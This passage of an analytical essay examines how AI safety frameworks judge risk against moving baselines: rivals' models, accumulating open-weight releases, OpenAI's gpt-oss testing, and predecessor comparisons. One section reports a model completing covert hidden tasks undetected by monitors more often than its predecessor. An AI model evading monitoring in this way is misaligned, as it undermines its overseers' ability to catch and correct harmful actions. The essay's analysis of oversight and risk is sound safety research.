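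| Meta, February 2025 | Existing tools, including other frontier models | Already part of the baseline |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Current tools and information, including open-weight models | Already part of the baseline |
| Amazon, February 2025 | Public research and existing tools | Unclear |

The first three companies can still weaken their response because of a rival, but only after classifying the model as dangerous. If the threshold itself uses a rolling baseline, a company may never classify its model as dangerous, because it can conclude that the model adds nothing new. It then doesn't have to announce a lowered safeguard or justify an exception.

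Frameworks also change in steps. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed changes to them, compares earlier and later wordings. In one pair, a developer first promised not to release a model at its "high" risk level, and later allowed release if safeguards had reduced the risk to a moderate level. The later rule may well be sensible, but someone who compares each version only with the one before can miss how far a policy has moved. Anthropic, for example, excluded rivals' models in 2023 but accepted them in 2026 as part of the case for going ahead.

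### Why count rivals' models at all?

Suppose a company's model refuses to help with a cyberattack, but an equally capable free model agrees. An attacker will probably use the free one, so the refusal prevents little harm. The company has still paid for the safeguard and probably annoyed some legitimate users whose requests looked suspicious. Williams and colleagues accept that scaling back safeguards in such a case seems reasonable at first sight.

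A permanently fixed baseline has other drawbacks. The Frontier Model Forum points out that real-world threats change over time, sometimes for reasons unrelated to AI. If a textbook published in 2025 gives the same instructions as a new model, a comparison with 2021 would count those instructions as risk added by the model, even though anyone can now find them in the book. The Forum also doubts that a developer could maintain a fixed standard for long without industry-wide or international rules, because competitors with weaker safeguards would have an advantage.

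A relative baseline can also help evaluators decide where to focus their limited attention. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* proposes the most intensive testing, with outside audits and continuous monitoring, for open-weight models that exceed the best closed ones. Models at the same level would get standard tests, and those well below it would get lighter checks. This directs evaluators towards the models most likely to bring new dangers. But the best closed models keep improving, so a model that would need an outside audit this year could get a light check if it were released in two years, even though it could do the same damage.

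Anthropic makes a broader argument for taking rivals into account. If careful developers pause while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace of development, and the careful ones will lose the ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for. The argument is a stronger reason to keep developing models than to remove protections from a finished one, because a company can usually keep competing with a filter against weapons questions in place, unless the filter is so expensive or intrusive that customers leave.

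Strict safeguards can also help a company commercially. Williams and colleagues list possible advantages, including customers' trust, easier recruitment and more influence over future regulation.

Other industries offer little precedent for the practice. The closest case Williams and colleagues found is biosecurity research, where one more laboratory working with a virus that many others already study may add relatively little risk, but those laboratories work under strict regulation. For AI, the EU's Code of Practice appears to permit comparisons with open models for security measures but is less clear about other safeguards.

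### When is a safeguard really redundant?

If a developer lowers a safeguard against misuse to match an equally capable rival, the total risk stays the same only if attackers know about the rival's unprotected model, can easily switch to it and gain nothing from using both. Williams and colleagues doubt all three conditions. An attacker may choose a famous chatbot without knowing that a lesser-known model would be more helpful. Switching is probably easy in most cases, but moving from a hosted chatbot to an open-weight model can require computing equipment and technical skill.

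To see how much these conditions matter, suppose 100 people want help with an attack, and access to one unprotected model gives each a 2% chance of success. Company X's model has strong safeguards, and company Y's has none. If 70 of the 100 know about Y's model and 56 of those can switch to it, about 1.1 attacks should succeed while X keeps its safeguards.

If X removes them, the 44 people who could not use Y's model can now use X's. The other 56 can use both, which in this example raises each person's chance to 3%. The expected number of successful attacks rises to about 2.6:

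56 × 3% + 44 × 2% = 2.56

So X's safeguards were preventing more than half of the expected attacks, even though an equally capable unprotected model was available. If all 100 people had known about Y's model, could have switched to it, and had gained nothing from combining the two models, the expected number of attacks would have been 2 with or without X's safeguards. These numbers are invented, but someone who wants to remove a safeguard would need real estimates of the same quantities.

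The argument is weaker for accidents, which increase with use. Even if a rival's chatbot harms its own users' mental health, X's users lose protection if X removes the equivalent safeguard. Williams and colleagues think the same may hold for structural risks, which arise from how AI changes the institutions and incentives around it.

The argument is even weaker for loss of control, because a second unsafe model adds another chance of disaster and the two might make each other worse. OpenAI's clause still covers every danger that its framework tracks. According to METR's comparison, these include AI self-improvement as well as biological, chemical and cyber threats. The argument makes some sense for a weapons recipe but much less for AI systems that could improve themselves, yet the clause permits weaker safeguards in both cases.

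### Can a company judge its rival's model?

A developer still has to verify that the conditions hold, a task Williams and colleagues divide into three steps. The developer must establish that the other model has crossed the danger threshold, that it lacks equivalent safeguards, and that lowering the developer's own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the total risk.

The first step is difficult even for a company's own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections in May 2025, it had not yet determined for certain whether the model needed them. Such judgments were still difficult in February 2026, when Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a threshold for automated AI research. The company said that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgment than it would like. For a rival's model, a company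 may have only public test results, which can be incomplete, hard to compare or exaggerated.

Judging a rival's safeguards may be harder. Companies keep some of them secret, and an outsider who sees only a model's answers may not notice protections that operate outside those answers. Two companies can also reach the same level of protection by different methods. Developers appear to lack rigorous ways to measure the effectiveness of even their own safeguards.

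A company that overestimates its rival's capabilities, or overlooks its rival's safeguards, will wrongly conclude that its own safeguards are redundant, which can lead to an unjustified exception. Commercial pressure pushes towards that conclusion. Even without bias, a company that had an 80% chance of getting each of the three steps right would get all three right only about half the time, if mistakes were independent.

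Companies can reduce these errors by letting each other test their models, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done. But Williams and colleagues found that none of the frameworks explains how the company would carry out the three steps or deal with the difficulties.

### Sudden and gradual erosion

Safety standards could fall suddenly if one developer drops an important safeguard and its competitors follow. They could also fall gradually, through many small changes that each look harmless. Williams and colleagues consider both plausible, and OpenAI's conditions protect against them to different degrees.

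Suppose ten companies, including OpenAI, each block 99% of dangerous requests, and one of the others suddenly cuts its rate to 50%. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than that developer would still allow it to drop to 51%. It would then let through 49% of dangerous requests instead of 1%. The separate condition that overall risk must not increase meaningfully should prevent this.

The promise to stay ahead does prevent standards from falling further. If every developer followed it, none could adopt weaker safeguards than the least careful developer and so lower the baseline for the rest. A developer outside the arrangement still could, and if it removed all its safeguards, almost any protection would count as "more protective".

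If OpenAI announces a change, as it has promised to, outsiders can challenge it. But competitors would also learn that OpenAI had weakened its safeguards, and they could use that to justify weakening their own. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warned that companies might not wait for an announcement. If each company counts the models it expects from competitors in its baseline, each may behave recklessly partly because it predicts that the others will. A few months later, Anthropic's October 2024 clause covered developers who were only "on track" to pass a threshold.

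The gradual route depends on what counts as a small increase. OpenAI uses the word "meaningfully" and Anthropic used "small" in 2024, but neither company gave a number. If ten companies each raised the total risk by 1% every month, the total would be about 10% higher after one month and more than three times as high after a year. Every company could still honestly report that its own changes had been small. OpenAI's conditions apply to each adjustment separately and don't limit the sum of adjustments across the industry.

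A company can also make each increase smaller by releasing models more often. Two releases that each raise risk by 1% look safer than one that raises it by 2%, although together they raise it slightly more. Percentages can mislead too, because they leave out the size of the original risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* gives the example that heart attacks kill far more people than sharks do, so a 5% rise in deaths would be many more people for heart attacks than for sharks. The paper therefore recommends stating even marginal risk in absolute terms, such as the expected number of additional deaths. This would make it easier to add up the effects of many releases, if someone collected the figures.

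The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers could commit to safety standards at least as strict as the industry's current level, and share enough information for others to check. This would help as long as everyone kept the commitment. But if the industry's level fell, the standard developers had committed to meet would fall too.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* says that comparing a new model with other available models can be useful but should not be the only comparison. An evaluator could give the same task to people with a search engine, people with a rival's model and people with the new model. Comparing the new model's group with the search engine group would show how much danger AI had added altogether, and comparing it with the rival's group would show how much this release had added. The extra group would make the study more expensive,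 but the evaluator would not have to choose between the two baselines.

### Does a rival's risk excuse one's own?

Some critics object to judging systems by their marginal risk even when the calculation is correct. In the online dispute over the practice, one critic imagined a laboratory with security so poor that it has a 1% chance of starting a pandemic each month. Its managers then learn that another laboratory is just as careless. Few people would say this makes the first laboratory's conduct acceptable. Anthropic took much the same position on language models in 2023.

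The critic added that if there are ten frontier developers, one company's share of the risk is roughly a tenth, and a tenth of an unacceptable chance of human extinction is probably unacceptable too. But a company's share can be much smaller. In the earlier example of three developers who each carry an independent 80% risk of disaster, the third adds only 3.2 percentage points to the total risk.

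That answers the critic's estimate, but it also shows a problem with using marginal risk as an excuse. Each of the three developers can truthfully claim that the risk would be only 3.2 points lower without it. Those shares add up to less than 10 of the 99 points, so nobody takes responsibility for the other 90 or so. When risks are small, the shares add up to nearly the whole risk. If three independent developers each carry a 1% risk of disaster, the third adds almost exactly a third of the total.

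The critic conceded that the first estimate, which treated developers' risks as independent, had been too simple. Developers use similar technology, so their risks are probably linked. If one company's methods turn out to be unsafe, its competitors' methods may well be unsafe too, so an additional developer adds less risk than that estimate implies. But more developers also mean more competition, which could make all of them less careful.

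Both calculations also leave out the possibility of an agreement, because they treat the other developers' plans as fixed and measure only what one company changes by joining in. If all three stopped, the risk in the example would fall from 99% to zero. A developer who believed the figures would have a strong selfish reason to want that, since an 80% risk of disaster is a bad bet even for the developer that finishes first. The critic saw this as mainly a coordination problem, in which each company would be willing to hold back if it could trust the others to do the same.

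Courts have dealt with similar excuses. Williams and colleagues describe a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, when exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mining company can argue that the worker would have become ill anyway. Some jurisdictions reject that defence and hold every company liable for failing to protect its workers. An AI developer that weakens an existing safeguard could find it particularly hard to defend itself, because its earlier precautions would show that it knew about the risk.

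Another reply to the critic was that people work on advanced AI because they believe their involvement makes a good outcome more likely, not because the marginal risk is small. The critic answered that the objection was to using marginal risk as an official standard, whatever individuals believed. Anthropic's current policy combines the two arguments. When the company relies on the risk from rivals to justify going ahead, it must also discuss the benefits of continuing, including its ability to contribute to safety research and policy.

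That is a better argument than pointing to a rival's recklessness, but it needs different evidence. A company would have to show that its presence at the frontier reduces risk by more than it adds through its own models and the extra competition it creates. It could reduce risk if, for example, competitors adopted its safety methods or governments acted on its warnings.

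## Do open-weight releases reset the baseline for later models?

A company that weakens a safeguard because of a rival's model is relying on that model to stay available. A closed model may not, because people can use it only through its developer's service, and the developer can add a filter, block a user or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model can't do this to copies people have already downloaded. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) points out that a developer can stop further downloads with the help of hosting sites, but cannot revoke existing copies. People can also pass those copies on, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that even Llama-3.1-405B, a very large open model, fits on a USB stick.

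Open models therefore accumulate. For any test of dangerous abilities, the best open score at time t is

B(t) = the highest score of any open model released up to t

B can never fall. It stays level when a new model only equals the best one, and it rises when a new model scores even slightly higher.

The risk from an open model can fall after its release, even if its test scores stay the same. If companies that sell synthetic DNA screen their orders more carefully, every model becomes less useful for making a biological weapon, including those people have already downloaded. Suppose people who use the best open model succeed in 3% of attempts at some attack, and better screening cuts this to 1.5%. The baseline has halved, even though the model is still available. Developers then have to measure the baseline again. A developer who kept using the old 3% could release a model that pushed the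 rate back up to 3%, cancelling the benefit of the screening, and still report no added risk.

### A six-step test for added risk

Kapoor and colleagues wrote at a time when researchers disagreed sharply about open models and biological weapons. Some had found that open language models could give accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics. Others replied that the same information was already on the internet. To make such arguments more precise, Kapoor and colleagues proposed that anyone assessing the misuse of open models should:

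1. identify the threat, including who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources
2. describe the risk that exists without open models
3. describe the defences that exist without open models
4. look for evidence of marginal risk from open models
5. consider how easily new or adapted defences could deal with that added risk
6. state the uncertainties and assumptions

They checked seven earlier studies against these steps and found that only one covered them all. The other six may still have been right about the danger, but they did not show that open models had increased it.

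The framework gave opposite results for two kinds of misuse. Attackers had used automated tools to find security flaws in software long before language models existed, and defenders could use the new models too, so Kapoor and colleagues judged the added risk low. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of people made without their consent. People could already make these with Photoshop, but open image models made it much easier for non-experts. Many of these models run on a phone or laptop, and Kapoor and colleagues expected people to go on misusing the ones already released even if later models had robust safeguards.

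The developer of a new image model could argue that it adds little to this harm because older open models already make the same images. That argument works only if the baseline includes the older models, and steps 2 and 3 leave them out. Someone who followed these steps for the tenth open image model would still start from a world with no open image models, and so would measure the harm added by all open image models together.

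Step 4 also allows other baselines, real or hypothetical. For example, an evaluator could compare an open release with a release of the same model through a controlled service. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that the controlled version would be safe, since its safeguards can also fail.

The framework was not meant as a complete rule for deciding on releases. It has no way to weigh benefits against added risk, covers only known dangers, and leaves out scenarios in which AI systems take over.

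### How the international consensus changed

By 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* recorded a "high-level consensus" that people should judge the risks of openness by marginal risk. It described research on chatbots from 2023 in which people with internet access alone found information about biological weapons at about the same rate as people who also had a chatbot. But it also described several studies that linked the open release of image generators to a significant increase in child sexual abuse material and in sexual images of people who had not consented.

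According to the 2025 report, this approach avoids baseline creep only if companies or regulators first set a stable threshold for tolerable risk and compare each marginal risk against it. Experts had agreed that marginal risk should be measured, but the report noted that most research did not evaluate it for open models.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, is more reserved. It calls marginal risk "one approach", says the estimates are complex and depend on context, and repeats that small increases in risk can compound over successive releases.

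The definition changed as well. The 2025 report's section on open models gave closed models and other technologies as examples of what to compare an open model with. The 2026 definition refers to "existing models or other technologies", which would include open models already released. The change may be accidental, but under the 2026 wording each open release becomes part of the baseline for the next.

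### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight models since GPT-2 in 2019. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company tested the larger model for misuse in biology and cybersecurity. This is the best-documented case of a developer comparing a new open model with earlier ones, because OpenAI published the comparison and confirmed that it contributed to the release decision.

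OpenAI asked whether a skilled, well-funded attacker could raise gpt-oss to "High", the level at which its framework calls for strong safeguards. It also asked whether gpt-oss would significantly advance the dangerous biological abilities of open models as a group. The High threshold is fixed, at least on paper, while the comparison with other open models changes with every release.

Wallace and colleagues gave the comparison with existing technology more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases, because a developer can do little once the weights are public. This is an odd reason to rely more on a comparison, since the inability to undo a mistake seems at least as good a reason to rely more on the fixed threshold.

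To estimate the worst case, OpenAI made versions of gpt-oss meant to show the most an expert attacker could get from it with at least a million dollars' worth of computing. It compared them with three open models from Chinese developers (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with o3, its own closed model, which it had already judged to be below High. If the worst-case gpt-oss did no better than o3, it was probably below High too.

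The biology results were:

| Biology test | Worst-case gpt-oss against open models | Against o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Practical laboratory knowledge, multiple choice | About the same as Kimi K2 | One point better |
| Errors in published laboratory procedures | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 | Worse |
| Long answers on biological threats | No clear difference from any of the three | Worse |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | Clearly better than the others | Worse |
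| Four tests by SecureBio, average | About 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 | About the same |

SecureBio is a non-profit organisation that studies risks from biotechnology. The other tests were OpenAI's own.

In cybersecurity, every version of gpt-oss scored below o3. OpenAI also asked the models to break into five simulated computer networks, and none of them, including o3, broke into any without hints. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High in either field.

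This conclusion was less secure in biology than in cybersecurity. METR (2025), in a review of OpenAI's methods, called o3 "close to OpenAI's High threshold". On three of four biology tests, o3 had beaten the expert standard. On the fourth, which covered published procedures, the median expert scored 42% and all the models scored lower, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). A model slightly weaker than o3 was therefore below the threshold, but not necessarily by much.

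The worst-case gpt-oss was generally the most capable of the open models compared. But when OpenAI tested the version it planned to release, without web access, on most tests another open model already scored at or near the same level. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier.

OpenAI had not prepared worst-case versions of the other three models or given them the same tools, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore underestimated what those models could do. The rivals would probably have scored higher with equal treatment, so the comparison erred on the side of caution about whether gpt-oss was ahead. The baseline is less reassuring, because the rivals may have been more dangerous than their scores suggested, and nobody had measured how dangerous they really were.

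The choice of o3 made gpt-oss look safer in another way. For the biology tests, OpenAI used a version of o3 without its usual refusals, to estimate the most an attacker might get from the public version by evading its safeguards. Real users of o3 faced those safeguards, and OpenAI could block users. An attacker who downloads gpt-oss faces no such barrier, so gpt-oss could pose more risk than o3 even if the two models score the same.

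Wallace and colleagues also list sources of uncertainty in their results. Most of the tests covered harmless tasks that resemble steps in an attack, and some margins of error were several points wide. Test scores also don't measure practical differences, such as how easy a model is to run, so two models with the same score could carry different risks if one worked on much cheaper equipment.

### The baseline moved during the test

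OpenAI initially compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528. Partway through the assessment, other developers released Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2, and OpenAI added both to the comparison. OpenAI reports in the model card that these models had advanced far enough that gpt-oss "does not significantly advance the state of the art" on the relevant biology tests.

So the model under test stayed much the same while its baseline rose. The SecureBio results give some idea of the older baseline. SecureBio finished its analysis before the newer models came out, so the only other open model in it was DeepSeek R1-0528, which the worst-case gpt-oss beat by 3 to 5 points. It is hard to say whether that would have counted as a significant advance, because OpenAI didn't define "significantly" with a number in its conclusion.

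Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, object that OpenAI's approach rests on "a moving target". They note that OpenAI delayed the release in July 2025 for more safety testing. Extra weeks of testing also give other developers time to release stronger models, which makes the comparison easier to pass, though such a delay is usually a sign of caution and may well have been one here.

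The objection that OpenAI decided without external oversight is partly right. OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and another outside expert to review its methods, and it acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations. But METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and did not assess whether OpenAI should release the model.

METR also asked for clear criteria for High. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but it did not share them or the reasons for them. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* called for a stable limit. OpenAI may well have one, but outsiders cannot check where it is or whether it has moved.

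Wallace and colleagues recommend that developers of open models consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk. They warn that if developers rely on comparisons alone, a series of releases could "progressively push the frontier to high or critical levels" without a clear jump at any point.

### Did the new baseline change the decision?

OpenAI's documents show that the baseline moved and that the newer models supported OpenAI's finding, but they do not show that the company accepted more risk as a result.

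Showing that Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 affected OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss would require evidence that the company would have withheld it if DeepSeek R1-0528 had remained the strongest open rival. There is some reason to doubt that it would have. OpenAI had concluded that gpt-oss was below High, and that conclusion did not depend on either of the newer models. It might also have regarded a lead of a few points over DeepSeek as too small to matter.

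There is also weak evidence that the newer models influenced OpenAI's decision. OpenAI chose to add them, and its model card cites them directly in support of the conclusion. If they had made no difference, the company could have relied on the comparison with DeepSeek. The evidence is weak because developers often add support for decisions they would have made anyway.

Clear proof of baseline creep would be a model that its developer judged too dangerous against the old baseline but acceptable against the new one, with no improvement in defences in between. A developer could test for this by recording its verdict before it updates the comparison group. For gpt-oss, OpenAI could have published one result against DeepSeek alone and another against all three rivals, so that readers could see how much of the reassurance came from the model itself and how much from the timing of its release.

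### Releases after gpt-oss

Özcan and colleagues report that within weeks of gpt-oss, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar ability without presenting comparable evaluations. Their paper *Beyond the Binary* (2025) reports that Meta had released its most advanced open models earlier that year without publishing an assessment against its own safety framework, which did not require it to publish one. The paper concludes that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release openly.

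An open-weight release can reset the baseline even for a careful developer. Suppose developer X tests each model and won't release one that scores more than 2 points above the best open-weight model. Its new model is 10 points ahead, so X waits. Developer Y then releases an equally capable open-weight model without assessing it. X tests again, finds that its model is no longer ahead, and can release it. X has followed its rule throughout, but the rule only delayed its release until another developer had released an equally capable model.

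Z.AI, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, later wrote the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. The framework recommends worst-case tests, along with comparisons against existing tools and closed models. It also recommends that developers periodically review whether the cumulative trend in capabilities has changed the appropriate threshold for release.

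Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages. It first gave vetted security partners access in controlled settings, citing the risk of misuse. It then offered wider access through its own service, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. A developer that releases a model this way can still restrict or withdraw it during the early stages, before it becomes a permanent part of the baseline. The framework's account of the release does not name the models, if any, that Z.AI used as a baseline.

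Comparisons between open models are still uncommon. According to the framework, most current evaluations do not systematically compare models with existing alternatives. This makes it hard to tell whether later models were judged against gpt-oss. Researchers could trace the ancestry of surgical meshes because manufacturers had to name the device they were comparing with. AI developers have no such duty, so a later company may have used gpt-oss as its baseline without saying so, or may have made no comparison at all.

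### The gap between open and closed models

Closed models can serve as a baseline for open ones too. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* estimates that the best closed models are less than a year ahead of the best open ones on prominent tests. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) cites a range of six months to a year from the research organisation Epoch AI. Both estimates rest on data from 2025. In 2024, Epoch had estimated a gap of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task.

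The gap can be smaller on particular tests. Zhang cites two open models that briefly matched or passed closed ones. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, released in December 2025, scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-5 on many reasoning tests. Kimi K2.5 had the best results of any model for some kinds of web search when it came out in January 2026. These results do not show how dangerous either model was in biology or cybersecurity.

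If open models trail closed ones by a steady gap, it can be almost impossible for an open release to fail a comparison with them. Suppose the best closed model scores 40 on some dangerous task this year, 50 next year and 60 the year after, and open models follow one year behind. The best open model always scores 10 points below the best closed one, so a rule that compares the two will pass every open release, even though the open score rises by 10 points each year.

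The framework by Concordia AI and Z.AI recommends counting an open model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one, because open models lack some of the protections that closed ones can have. On this view, being a year behind is not enough to make an open model acceptable.

The gap also suggests roughly when the two tests OpenAI applied to gpt-oss could start to give different results. In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent, a closed model, as High in biology and chemistry. If open models were a year behind in biology as well as on general tests, they would have reached a similar level by about July 2026. This estimate extrapolates from general scores, and ChatGPT Agent's tools may account for part of its ability. But Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace.

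Once one open model has reached High, a comparison with it would favour releasing a new model of equal ability. The fixed threshold would favour holding the new model back, because High requires safeguards that the developer could not maintain after publishing the weights. Concordia AI and Z.AI's framework suspends the release of any model that crosses one of its "red lines", which cover the worst dangers, with no exception for models that only match an earlier release. OpenAI did not have to choose between the two tests for gpt-oss, because it judged that the model had passed both.

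## What happens when a system is compared with its own predecessor?

A developer that compares a new model with its own previous one avoids most of the guesswork of judging a rival's model. If the two models differ only slightly, the developer can argue that the tests and safety arguments for the old one still apply to the new one, much as an aircraft maker relies on the approval of an earlier version of the same aircraft.

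Comparing a new model with its predecessor saves a lot of work. Some tests of whether a model could help with biological weapons require experts or volunteers to spend hours or days on a task with the model. Repeating them for every minor update would be slow and expensive, and would usually give the same result. But similarity to the old model shows that the new one is safe enough only if the old one was, and the comparison can't establish that.

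### Fewer tests for Claude Opus 5

Anthropic relied on such comparisons several times in 2026. For example, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, which describes the model's tests and safeguards, the company concluded that Opus 4.8 did not advance the frontier beyond Anthropic's most capable model. In June, it reached the same conclusion about Claude Sonnet 5 in that model's *System Card* (2026).

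Anthropic's July 2026 *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 shows how this reasoning can reduce testing. Anthropic says it may omit expensive investigations for a model that does not advance the frontier, because they are unlikely to change the risk assessment. It therefore ran only automated tests on Opus 5 for chemical and biological risks. It did not have experts try to get dangerous help from the model, or run uplift trials, which measure how much a model improves people's performance on a task.

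The reference for judging Opus 5 was Claude Mythos 5, which experts had tested. The automated results did not clearly show that Opus 5 was weaker. Opus 5 scored 0.59 on a virology test, against 0.56 for Mythos 5, and did at least as well at predicting whether altered virus shells would assemble correctly.

Anthropic ranked Mythos 5 higher because of a separate experiment, in which each model had 24 hours and $10,000 to plan a protein-design project. The goal was 30 designs that would attach to one protein but not to a nearly identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. An early version of Opus 5 delivered 17 in one attempt and none in the other. It kept getting stuck checking its own work.

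The difference is striking, but it comes from one run of Mythos 5 and two of Opus 5. A model that succeeded in half of such attempts would fail twice in a row a quarter of the time. Anthropic acknowledges that it did not repeat the experiment at scale, and that automated tests may miss improvements that matter in real research. Tests with human experts might have settled the question, but the company skipped them because it had already judged Opus 5 to be no further ahead.

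The ranking also affected the safeguards. Anthropic gave Opus 5 the same level of biological protection as Opus 4.8, whereas it had restricted access to some of Mythos 5's biology research abilities.

Scores this close can change order when the test changes. By September, Anthropic had updated the software for the virology test, and Opus 5 now scored 0.55, below Mythos 5 at 0.59. The company does not consider such differences meaningful, which is reasonable, but it also means the scores can't show which model is more capable.

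Anthropic's index of general ability has the same problem. In July, Opus 5 scored 162.1 and Mythos 5 scored 161.3, with margins of error of several points. Anthropic treated Opus 5 as a non-frontier model, although its score was nominally the highest the company had measured. In September, the company described Opus 5 as "our previous frontier" on this index. The two descriptions need not conflict, because general ability differs from ability in biology. But when a company's testing depends on whether a model is at the frontier, it has to decide which models qualify even when it can barely tell them apart.

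### A successor that was better at evading monitoring

Anthropic did run tests with human experts for its next leading model, according to the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. But it carried over its argument about alignment risk from its August 2026 Risk Report and discussed what had changed. Alignment risk is the danger that a model causes serious harm by acting against its developer's intentions.

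One claim in that argument is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly. On LinuxArena, which measures how often a model gets away with a hidden task, Mythos 5.1 did 1.6 to 2.1 times as well as Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April. Anthropic replied that it had also strengthened its monitoring, by using a newer model to look for suspicious behaviour. It therefore compared each model against the monitor of its own time:

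| Model and monitor | Success at hidden tasks |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, older monitor | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1, newer monitor, extended reasoning off | 22% |
| Mythos 5.1, newer monitor, extended reasoning on | 13.9% |

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 was not "significantly" more capable of undermining its oversight than Mythos Preview had been when deployed.

Including the monitor makes sense, because a hidden action does harm only if nobody catches it in time. But with extended reasoning off, the newer model succeeded about 50% more often than the older one. If each of the next three models raised the success rate by the same proportion, it would go from 22% to 32%, then 47%, then 69%. A developer that accepted the first increase as insignificant could accept each later one for the same reason.

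Anthropic compared Mythos 5.1 with Mythos Preview, even though it had released other models in between. This provides some protection against baseline creep, because small increases since April would still show up in the total.

### When does the count start?

A developer faces the same choice when deciding how much a model may change before it needs a new full test. Suppose a company requires this test whenever a model's effective compute (the computing power used in training, adjusted for more efficient methods) reaches four times that of the reference model. The company fully tests model A, then releases B, C and D, each with twice the effective compute of the one before.

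| Model | Compared with the previous release | Compared with A, the last model fully tested |
|---|---|---|
| B | 2 times | 2 times |
| C | 2 times | 4 times |
| D | 2 times | 8 times |

If the company compares each model with the previous release, it never has to run another full test. After ten doublings, its model would have 1,024 times A's effective compute, and the rule would still not have applied. If the company instead compares each model with the last one it fully tested, it must run a full test on C. C then becomes the reference, and D doesn't need a full test yet because it has only twice C's effective compute.

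Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, required an evaluation after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during training. It also required one every three months, to catch improvements from further training and better tools. OpenAI's first framework set the threshold at a twofold increase, and Google DeepMind's set it at a sixfold one.

The October 2024 version of Anthropic's policy required the company to check whether a model was "notably more capable" than "the last model that underwent a comprehensive assessment". This meant at least a fourfold increase in effective compute, as measured by automated tests in risky fields, or six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods. Under this wording, a company could not avoid a full test by splitting one large improvement into several small releases.

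METR's comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists nine of twelve companies as having frameworks that cover how often they evaluate models. Setting a frequency is not enough to prevent drift, though, if each evaluation only tests whether the model has changed much since the previous release.

In 2026, Anthropic replaced its rule with regular Risk Reports that cover all its models. The system card for each new release explains whether the model changes the latest report's conclusions. This schedule prevents comparisons from continuing indefinitely without an overall review. Between reports, however, Anthropic now partly bases how much it tests a model on its own judgment of whether the model advances the frontier. That judgment can reflect changes that effective compute doesn't capture, but it is harder for outsiders to check than a fixed multiple.

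Anthropic has also used a fixed baseline, Claude Opus 4.5. It promised sabotage risk reports, which assess the danger of a model undermining the company's work, for future frontier models more capable than that one. SOFX's *Anthropic Safety Report Finds AI Model Assisted Chemical Weapon Development in Testing* (2026) describes one of these reports. Because the baseline doesn't move, the promise still applies when a new frontier model is only slightly better than the last one.

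The promise applies only to "frontier" models, so it would not cover a later model that is more capable than Opus 4.5 but not at the frontier when it comes out. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 originally left out the word "frontier", and Anthropic corrected it in February 2026 to match the promise's original wording.

### "Similarly safe or safer" in the EU Code

The EU gives developers a formal way to use these comparisons. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes a voluntary code, published in July 2025, that helps companies show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Independent experts prepared the code, and the Commission confirmed that it is adequate for this purpose.

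The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice reduces some of a developer's duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a suitable reference model. The developer does not need independent outside evaluators for such a model, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an article on the Code. *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains that the developer may also be exempt from publishing summaries of its safety framework and model report.

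To qualify, the new model must perform comparably on benchmarks and be similar in characteristics such as architecture. Developers usually have this information only about their own models. The Code therefore mostly helps a company comparing a new model with its own earlier one, and is less useful for comparisons with a competitor's closed model.

The Code's definition of a "safe reference model" determines whether a model cleared this way can become the reference for the next one. Such a model must normally have completed the full process of risk assessment and mitigation, with its remaining risks judged acceptable and a report sent to the EU's AI Office. If a developer skipped part of this process because of a comparison, the natural reading is that the model cannot be a reference, but the Code does not say so explicitly. The developer might argue that the process was still complete because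 the Code permitted the exemption.

Suppose model A has had a full assessment, and its developer clears model B by comparing it with A. On the natural reading of the Code, the developer must also compare a later model, C, with A, but on a looser reading it may compare C with B. The difference matters because the Code lets developers disregard minor increases in capability that do not materially raise the risk. Comparing C with B lets the developer disregard one increase for B and another for C, whereas comparing C with A counts both increases together.

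On the natural reading, the baseline can change. C can become the reference for D if it later has a full assessment, but C's remaining risk must first be acceptable in its own right, not merely close to A's.

### What an absolute rating adds

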